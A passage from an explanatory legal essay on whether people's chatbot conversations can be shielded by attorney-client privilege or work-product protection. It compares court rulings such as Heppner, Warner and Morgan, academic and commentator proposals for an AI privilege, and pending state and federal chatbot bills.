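Rakoff rejected the work product claim even assuming that Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected to be charged. Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested the documents, and they conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them, though they affected it later. Rakoff reasoned that, under the Second Circuit's decisions, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. He declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in his district had protected a party's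 own materials without requiring a lawyer's direction.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) reached the opposite result in Michigan in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* on February 10, the day of the *Heppner* hearing. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused mainly because the company had filed its motion after the discovery deadline, but he also gave alternative reasons, including work-product protection. The federal civil rule protects materials prepared for litigation by a "party or its representative," so Warner could claim the protection without a lawyer. Patti described AI programs as "tools, not persons," and found that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, because waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

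The two results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning behind them. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that the Michigan order did not address attorney-client privilege, so the decisions conflict only on work product. Even on work product, the facts differ. Warner represented herself and was resisting a civil discovery demand, while Heppner had lawyers and his documents were seized under a search warrant.

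Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) relied on similar differences when she followed *Warner* in March, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* She wrote that the civil rule refers to parties, and that a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. Archie Morgan was suing V2X for employment discrimination. She still ordered him to name the AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, and barred him from putting such information into mainstream chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* discusses her order alongside a Kansas order from five days earlier, and predicts that courts will regulate AI through protective orders whatever they decide about privilege.

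Courts would have to choose between the two readings if a civil litigant who has a lawyer consulted a chatbot alone. The text of the civil rule favors that litigant. But *Shih* was a civil case, and Rakoff thought it was wrong. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites another civil case from the same district, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery* (2025), as reaching exactly the opposite conclusion from Rakoff's on work product.

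In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026), law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler side with the magistrate judges and argue that *Heppner* wrongly limited the doctrine to materials that lawyers create. They cite the civil rule and its criminal counterpart, which exempts from discovery documents "made by the defendant" during the investigation or defense of the case.

Roth and Wexler are persuasive about civil cases but less so about *Heppner*. The judge accepted that people who are not lawyers can create work product, as long as a lawyer directed them or the material would reveal a lawyer's thinking. He also found the criminal discovery rule irrelevant because it limits what a defendant must hand over before trial, and agents had seized these documents with a warrant. Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the Fifth Circuit refuses work-product protection to anything a client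 prepares. In 2017 a federal court in Alabama took the same view of notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about topics to discuss with his lawyers. Courts that won't protect such notes are unlikely to protect a chat log.

Work-product protection is also weaker than attorney-client privilege. In a civil case, an opponent can obtain a party's protected material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Roth and Wexler think the government might have been able to show such a need in *Heppner*.

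### Whether a client can choose the helper

Attorney-client privilege sometimes covers communications with people who are not lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit held that it could extend to a client's confidential exchanges with an accountant who worked for a law firm, if his help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the lawyer's advice. Judge Henry Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter for a client who speaks only a foreign language. He reasoned that the privilege applies whether the lawyer provides the interpreter or the client brings one.

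Building on that comparison, Roth and Wexler argue that the necessity test has never depended on whether the lawyer or the client chose the helper, though commentators on both sides of the *Heppner* debate have assumed otherwise. In 2020 the Second Circuit protected communications that included a consulting firm hired by the client. They conclude that a client should have the chance to prove that a chatbot was necessary, for example to organize facts for a meeting or to put an idea into words the lawyer would understand.

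The court in *Heppner* gave too much weight to the lack of a lawyer's instruction, since the lawyer need not be the one who chooses the helper. But *Kovel* denies the privilege to a client who wants the accountant's advice instead of the lawyer's. A client who first talks to his own accountant has no privilege for that conversation, even if he later consults a lawyer about the same matter. Judge Friendly admitted in *Kovel* that this line might look arbitrary. A man who asks Claude for possible defenses and then takes the answers to his lawyer is much closer to the client who talks to his accountant first than to one who speaks to his lawyer through an interpreter.

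Courts have applied the test unevenly since then. The Fourth Circuit wrote in 1991 that the privilege would cover a client's communications with his own agent if they were meant to help a lawyer serve him. The First Circuit requires the helper to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve a specialized purpose; convenience is not enough. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under the necessity test too.

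Their larger concern is the shortage of legal help. They describe public defenders in San Francisco so overburdened that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. They argue that a client of such a lawyer may need a chatbot for research the lawyer has no time to do. Courts have mostly applied the necessity test to lawyers who lacked a skill, such as accounting or a foreign language. The professors see no sharp difference between lacking a skill and lacking time, since a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the skill.

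Under that argument, almost any assistance could count as necessary if the lawyer is busy enough. It would also be hard to prove. The professors suggest that a client could submit an affidavit from the lawyer, but few lawyers will want to swear that they could not do the job properly. Heppner could hardly have made the argument, because he had a team from the large firm Quinn Emanuel.

Jonah Perlin defends a much simpler rule in a 2025 Bloomberg Law article that Roth and Wexler quote. He considers it decisive that "no lawyer is present in the communication," and says people should hire lawyers who can use the tools for them. His rule has the advantage that people can apply it before they type, while the necessity test depends on how a judge later interprets the facts. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that an uncertain privilege is little better than none. But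 Perlin's advice doesn't help people who can't afford a lawyer.

### Tool or person

Other critics would not apply the necessity test to chatbots. Elizabeth Guo, writing on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, accepts that the test governs human helpers but argues that a chatbot is a tool, like a notepad. As Roth and Wexler report, she cites cases in which courts protected notes clients had written for their lawyers in Google Docs or Google Slides, without considering whether the clients needed Google's help. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the judge had mistaken Claude for a person. By contrast, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that a chatbot takes part in a conversation.

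The tool argument is strongest against the finding that Heppner's conversations were not confidential. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* distinguishes two risks. A model is very unlikely to memorize one user's prompt in a form that another user could retrieve, even if the company trains on it, but the company may keep the prompt in its own records. Anthropic can keep consumer conversations for up to five years if the user has not opted out of training, while some commercial customers can arrange for it to discard prompts immediately.

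Storage by a company is a weak reason to deny confidentiality. Lawyers routinely use email and cloud services for privileged material, even though the providers reserve similar rights to process and disclose what customers store. Roth and Wexler add that a client has to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation private, but doesn't have to guarantee its secrecy or investigate the fine print. *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided four months after *Heppner*, also makes it harder to argue that people share information with a company just by using its service. But *Chatrie* can't supply the other elements of a privilege, just as a diary in a locked drawer isn't privileged even though it has full Fourth Amendment protection.

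Calling a chatbot a tool does not settle whether the privilege applies, because a chatbot, unlike a notepad, can supply a legal theory that the client had never thought of. Roth and Wexler therefore reject the comparison with Google Docs, which would give clients nearly absolute secrecy even for gratuitous prompts that did little to help their lawyers. They suggest that chatbots may belong between Google Docs and a human expert, perhaps with a lighter burden than showing necessity.

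That middle position fits how people use chatbots better than either label does. A client who asks Claude to put dates in order for a meeting with a lawyer is using it much like a word processor, but if he then asks which defense is strongest, he is consulting it. Both prompts may appear in one conversation, so a judge might have to review the log message by message, as Judge Schofield's order in *Kim* allows.

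McCormack and Klapper also frame the issue as waiver, arguing that typing privileged information into software should not forfeit the privilege. Roth and Wexler object that this does not protect the chatbot conversation itself. Suppose a client tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and writes the same confession in his diary that night. The diary entry does not waive the privilege for the talk with the lawyer, but police who find the diary with a warrant can still use the confession in it. Similarly, a confession typed into a chatbot needs its own privilege.

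The professors are right that the main holding in *Heppner* was that the conversations had never been privileged. In a footnote, though, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. McCormack and Klapper's argument does counter that footnote, and the footnote could hurt clients more than the holding does. The New York City Bar Association warns that a waiver of attorney-client privilege can extend to everything the client and lawyer said on the same subject. A client who pastes one paragraph of a lawyer's email into a chatbot for a plain-English explanation could then lose protection for the rest of the advice. That would be a harsh penalty for trying to understand a lawyer, and software companies routinely process people's email without this result.

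### The same prompt from four users

Suppose investors have sued a businessman for fraud, and someone types into a consumer chatbot, "Could he argue that he relied on his accountants?" The investors later demand the log. The table shows how each approach would probably treat the prompt, depending on who typed it.

| Who typed the prompt | *Heppner* | Necessity test and party work product | Chatbot as a tool |
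|---|---|---|---|
| The businessman, with no lawyer | No attorney-client privilege; work product doubtful | No attorney-client privilege; work product likely | No attorney-client privilege; work product likely |
| The businessman, who has a lawyer but acts alone | Neither | Attorney-client privilege only if he shows necessity; work product likely | Attorney-client privilege if he was preparing to consult the lawyer; work product likely |
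| The businessman, on his lawyer's instructions | Attorney-client privilege arguable; work product likely | Attorney-client privilege only if he shows necessity; work product likely | Both likely |
| The lawyer | Work product likely; attorney-client privilege undecided | Both likely | Both likely |

The approaches differ most over a client who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot on his own, as Heppner did. Perlin would deny him attorney-client privilege. Guo's approach would protect him most easily, since he would need to show only that he was preparing confidentially to consult his lawyer. Roth and Wexler would require him to prove that his lawyer's work depended on the exchange with the chatbot.

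A lawyer's instruction helps most under *Heppner*, because it makes the prompt part of the lawyer's own preparation. Even with an instruction, a consumer account's privacy policy could still defeat attorney-client privilege. Under the necessity test, an instruction is useful evidence but neither required nor sufficient.

A lawyer's own chatbot conversations are the most likely to be protected. Courts give lawyers' mental impressions almost absolute protection as work product, and have treated legal research for a client as privileged even when the lawyer uses a commercial database. A lawyer who uses a chatbot carelessly could still breach the duty to protect client information, but Roth and Wexler note that only the client can waive the privilege.

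If the businessman has no lawyer, *Warner* and *Morgan* support protecting the prompt as work product. *Heppner* supports the opposite result because no lawyer was involved, though it did not concern a self-represented litigant. The necessity test can't give him attorney-client privilege because there is no lawyer for the chatbot to assist. People with the least access to legal help must therefore rely on work product, which covers only preparation for litigation that has begun or that they have real reason to expect. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a lease allows a rent increase, before any dispute has arisen, would have neither protection under any of these approaches.

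## Proposals for a new AI privilege or a confidentiality law

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with chatbots whether or not a lawyer was involved. He wrote on X that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor," according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025). Fox Business' *OpenAI to appeal copyright ruling in NY Times case* reported that he also suggested spousal privilege might be a better comparison. His posts did not say what the privilege would cover or what exceptions it would have.

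Altman was reacting to a court order in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that OpenAI would normally have erased. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the company kept them in a separate system that only a few legal and security staff could open. On October 9, 2025, the court ended this requirement, with some exceptions, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

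Users learned from this episode that they cannot count on deletion, because a judge in an unrelated lawsuit can order the company to keep what they have erased. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, since OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

OpenAI had its own reasons to want a privilege. It was the defendant, and the chats were potential evidence against it. A privilege could also help its business by making users more comfortable with chatbots, a possibility Jonah Perlin raised in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn’t Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege*. These interests don't make Altman wrong, but a legislature should consider them when writing the rule. Users mostly need protection from the police, an employer or a spouse, while OpenAI would also benefit from being able to withhold other people's chats when it is sued.

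### The argument for a privilege

The historian Nils Gilman made a fuller case in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbot confessions*. He argued that privileges exist because some relationships benefit society only if people can speak candidly, and that many conversations with chatbots now fit that description. People often confide in a chatbot because they have no safe and affordable way to talk to a person. He predicted that if prosecutors can use those conversations as confessions, users will censor themselves and lose much of the benefit.

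There is little evidence about how a privilege would affect candor. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people often said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. But those who knew more about how companies use chat data were not reliably more worried or more careful. This suggests that many people will go on confiding without a privilege. If so, creating one would deprive the courts of evidence without making people much more candid. However, several participants had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections, and more people may become cautious as prosecutors read more chats aloud in court.

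The argument from dignity doesn't depend on how users behave. Roth and Wexler describe a theory that the attorney-client privilege is justified, despite its drawbacks, because a person in legal trouble should have at least one person on their side to talk to. A chatbot fits this theory poorly while its maker is free to use the conversation for its own purposes. Gilman's version, that private thought should be free from state intrusion, suits chatbots better, but it would apply equally to a diary, which has no privilege.

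The strongest argument concerns people who cannot get professional help. Roth and Wexler imagine a poor defendant who has no lawyer and must judge a plea offer, pick a jury and prepare to cross-examine witnesses. If he asks a chatbot for help, prosecutors might obtain his strategy before trial, though they could not have obtained the same prompts from a lawyer. Roth and Wexler would start with existing law. In *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, Vyas (2026) proposes giving people who represent themselves the strong work-product protection that lawyers have for their opinions, and applying it to the chatbot's replies as well. She would also have judges consider excluding such chats under the rule against unfair prejudice. Her proposal is easier to adopt than a new privilege, but it would not protect someone who asks a chatbot for medical or emotional help.

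### Robbins's objections

In November 2025 Ira Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, rejected the idea. Robbins, a law professor at American University, finds four elements in the privileges that US law already recognizes:

- a trusting human relationship
- an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the person who receives the communication
- a communication made for the protected purpose
- a public interest that outweighs the loss of evidence

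He thinks conversations with chatbots lack all four.

Robbins argues that the law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do an accountant's sums, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. Gilman answers that people treat chatbots as partners in conversation, and that the law has adapted to new forms of trust before. Robbins describes the existing privileges accurately, but a legislature doesn't have to copy them. The law protects what patients tell therapists because treatment depends on candor. If a chatbot's help depended on candor to the same degree, the absence of a human listener would be a weak reason to deny protection.

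The missing duty of confidentiality is easier to supply, because a statute creating the privilege could also impose the duty. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the provider examines them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might therefore have to bar the provider from reading protected conversations, which would deprive companies that train on them of valuable data.

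A privilege that depends on a chat's purpose is hard to apply because people use the same chatbot for recipes, legal questions and grief. Gilman would let users mark a session as protected in the app's settings, or claim the privilege later if the context supported it. Robbins expects people to relabel ordinary chats as protected, and doubts that courts could sort billions of conversations by purpose. But courts would need to sort only the few logs that somebody wants to use in a case. Still, one log can be very long, and a judge would need a lot of help to classify Rinderknecht's 8,000 interactions.

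The dispute over the public interest is largely about how to interpret *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). After a police officer shot and killed a man, she received counseling from a licensed social worker, and the man's family demanded the notes for their lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that federal courts must recognize a privilege for psychotherapy. Gilman cites the decision as proof that the law can add privileges. Robbins stresses that the Court relied on nearly uniform recognition by the states and a professional consensus that treatment requires confidentiality. He contrasts *Jaffee* with *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), where the Court refused to create a privilege for academic peer review.

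Robbins has the better reading for federal judges. Roth and Wexler are right that any federal district judge has the power to create an AI privilege, but few are likely to use it without a consensus among the states. Ward (2025), in *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?*, notes that courts have been reluctant to recognize even a privilege between parent and child. But *Jaffee* gives state legislatures no reason to wait, since the consensus it relied on grew out of state laws. It also helps the advocates that the Court covered social workers partly because they treat many people who can't afford a psychiatrist, since people turn to chatbots for the same reason.

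Robbins also warns of laundering, in which a party runs sensitive material through a chatbot and then claims that the material is privileged. Courts can handle the simplest version, because an executive who pastes an incriminating memo into ChatGPT still has the memo, and the opponent can demand it. Laundering is harder to address when an executive works out a dubious plan in a chatbot instead of in emails to colleagues, because no other copy exists. Roth and Wexler acknowledge the risk and would rely on judges to limit it case by case, with the burden of proof on whoever claims the privilege.

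His last major objection is that a privilege would protect AI companies from scrutiny by courts and regulators. The usual answer is that the privilege would belong to the user, who could waive it. For example, if a teenager dies after a chatbot encouraged his suicide, his estate could normally waive the privilege and use the log against the company. But waiver is impractical when the evidence consists of many other people's chats. In the copyright case, most of the millions of conversations OpenAI had to produce came from users with no connection to the dispute, and the plaintiffs could not have asked each of them for a waiver. A legislature could meet this objection by exempting de-identified logs, though people can sometimes be identified from what they wrote even after names are removed.

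### Bills in the states and Congress

No US legislature had enacted an evidentiary AI privilege by December 2026. Arizona went furthest. The single-sentence rule in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a communication with an AI privileged if the user would have been entitled to privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional." The House passed the bill 53 to 4 in February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it without a vote in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists its status as dead as of June 14.

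The bill's sponsor, the Republican lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to give a full account of the facts, including things they may have done wrong, to get good legal or medical advice. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reported that he preferred to let courts develop the details because technology moves too fast for a part-time legislature. The bill did not define artificial intelligence or limit what a provider could do with the chats. Courts would have had to decide whether a user who lets a company store and read a conversation has kept it confidential, the issue that counted against Heppner.

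Even a successful state law would have limited reach. Ward explains that, under the federal evidence rules, a state privilege applies in federal civil cases on issues that state law governs, but not in federal criminal cases. A California version of the Arizona bill would therefore not have helped Rinderknecht, nor would a New York version have helped Heppner.

Most other bills regulate chatbot companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific state bills in 2026. Their data provisions range from encryption requirements to bans on selling chat logs, according to the Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Five states had already passed chatbot laws in 2025, none of which created a privilege. Utah's, for example, limits when companies that offer mental health chatbots can sell or share what users type.

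The federal bill most relevant to evidence is the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Democratic Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on July 9 as H.R. 9619. It would:

- bar companies from selling chat logs, using them to target advertising, or training on an adult's chats without consent
- require them to delete a log when the user asks, and cap retention at five years in most cases
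- stop government entities from compelling a provider to hand over a log without a warrant

The bill's warrant clause would settle much of the uncertainty about the Stored Communications Act, but it oddly refers to section 2518 of the federal criminal code, which governs wiretaps. Investigators seeking a wiretap order must show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous, so the bill may demand more than a normal search warrant does. Courts would also have to work out how to apply section 2518 to stored communications, because it was written for live ones.

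The bill would give users little help against a private opponent. The warrant clause covers only the government, and the enforcement section allows penalties and lawsuits but doesn't exclude any evidence. The deletion clause has no exception for an order like Judge Wang's, so a company could face conflicting duties. Another clause would bar providers from claiming that chat logs are confidential. The clause is meant to stop misleading advertising, but opposing lawyers could cite it against a client who claims that a chatbot conversation was confidential enough for attorney-client privilege.

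Advocacy groups drafted the model for this bill, and legislators had introduced versions in seven states by July, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. New Jersey's later version, A5607, would generally limit retention to two years. It was still in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on November 17 (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Narrower federal bills would ban the sale of health and location data entered into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*) or add privacy safeguards for young users.

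Some legislators are moving in the opposite direction from Arizona. New York's S7263 would bar companies from letting chatbots give substantive guidance that amounts to practicing a licensed profession, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with a privilege for legal advice from a chatbot.

### How the designs differ

The table compares five ways to protect a chat log. Nobody has published a full text for a general privilege, so its row shows the broadest version of what Altman seemed to want.

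| Design | Who holds the right | What it covers | Exceptions | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General privilege | The user | Every conversation with a chatbot | None specified | Prosecutors and private litigants |
| Gilman's qualified privilege | The user | Requests for counsel and emotional processing | Immediate danger, harm already caused, crime and fraud | Prosecutors and private litigants; the provider must report danger |
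| Arizona's privilege for professional advice | The user, by implication | Conversations that would be privileged with a lawyer, doctor, therapist or priest | Probably those of the matching human privilege | Parties in Arizona courts and some federal civil cases |
| Robbins's statutory confidentiality | The user, with regulators enforcing it | How the provider keeps, uses and discloses sensitive chats | Emergencies and serious cases, under a judge's supervision | Mainly the provider; police and litigants need a judge's approval where the statute requires it |
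| No readable logs | Nobody, since the protection is technical | Whatever the provider cannot read | Copies on the user's device and data sent elsewhere | Nobody, but the provider has nothing to hand over |

None of the three privileges would stop the police from seizing a log with a valid warrant. Roth and Wexler explain that a privilege takes effect afterward, when a separate government team or a court-appointed special master removes protected material before the prosecutors see it. Those reviewers might still read the whole conversation. The user might also not know that the provider has received a demand for the log, so a statute would need to settle whether the provider can or must object on the user's behalf.

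Exceptions to a privilege let courts hear more evidence but make the privilege less predictable. In *Jaffee* the Supreme Court refused to let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, because a patient has to know in advance whether a conversation is protected. All but one of Gilman's exceptions are narrower than that kind of open-ended weighing. The other would require a provider to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believes that the user "has already caused harm." Therapists generally have no duty to report past crimes, apart from matters such as child abuse. Users who knew that the chatbot company had to report a confession would have good reason not to confess.

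Robbins would limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and how they use them, require independent audits, and punish companies that falsely describe a product as privileged. Judges would decide what an opposing party could see, using private review, redactions and protective orders. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion piece in The Hill, similarly calls for a "HIPAA for chatbots," referring to the federal health privacy law. But the International Center for Law & Economics notes that HIPAA allows disclosure under court orders and some subpoenas. A chatbot version might therefore stop advertisers from getting logs but still allow a jury to see them.

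The center thinks technical design may protect users sooner than new law. A model can run on the user's own device, or in a trusted execution environment, which isolates data during processing so that the provider can't read it. The provider then has no readable conversations to give the police or an opposing lawyer. But *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found that popular programs for running models at home leave complete, verbatim prompts on the user's computer, where investigators can recover them. Companies can also weaken voluntary safeguards later. And a provider that can't read conversations would struggle to carry out the duty to warn that Gilman wants.

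### Three logs under each design

The five designs would treat Rinderknecht's prompts differently. A general privilege would have kept all of them from the jury, including the reported threat to kill DoorDash's chief executive. Gilman, applying his own proposal to the case, would protect the message about burning a Bible, which was neither a plan for a crime nor an imminent threat, but would admit the cigarette question as the equivalent of an internet search. The Arizona wording, if it applied in federal criminal cases, could easily protect the cigarette question, which sought legal advice about fault for a fire, and admit the Bible message, in which he said he felt liberated and asked for no advice. The two proposals are both modeled on existing privileges but could produce opposite results for the most contested prompt in the case.

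A confidentiality law would probably have changed little for Rinderknecht, because agents had warrants, but a wiretap standard might have made the logs harder to get. If OpenAI had kept no readable logs, agents would still have had the screen recording from his phone, but they might not have had the later iCloud question.

Suppose next that a mother tells a chatbot she has thought about killing herself, and her husband demands the log in a custody dispute. A general privilege would keep it out. The Arizona bill would also keep it out of an Arizona court if she was seeking the kind of help a therapist gives, but the state's behavioral health privilege ends when a client presents a clear and imminent danger. Under Gilman's proposal, the provider would have to disclose the conversation if it believed she was in immediate danger. He doesn't explain whether the husband could then use it at trial,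 and federal courts disagree about whether a patient's statements can be used at trial after a therapist has given a warning. A legislature should treat emergency disclosure and use at trial separately, since sending an ambulance doesn't require giving the log to an opponent.

Robbins would let the judge read the mother's log privately and release only what bears on the children's safety. That protects the children better than an absolute privilege, but the mother could not know when she typed the message who would read it. Technical protection would prevent anyone from getting the log from the company, but her husband could still demand any copy on her phone.

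A tenant preparing for an eviction hearing without a lawyer would gain the most from a privilege. If the tenant asked a chatbot whether the landlord gave proper notice, the general, Gilman and Arizona versions would probably all cover the question, even if the tenant asked it before any dispute arose. Vyas's proposal would cover it only once litigation was under way or expected. The People-First Chatbot Act would not stop the landlord from demanding the log. Robbins opposes treating ordinary chatbot conversations as work product, so he would leave the tenant with protective orders and redactions. Many courts allow little discovery in eviction cases, so the landlord may never be able to demand the log. If discovery is available, the tenant's phone may still hold a copy even if the chatbot stores nothing on company servers.
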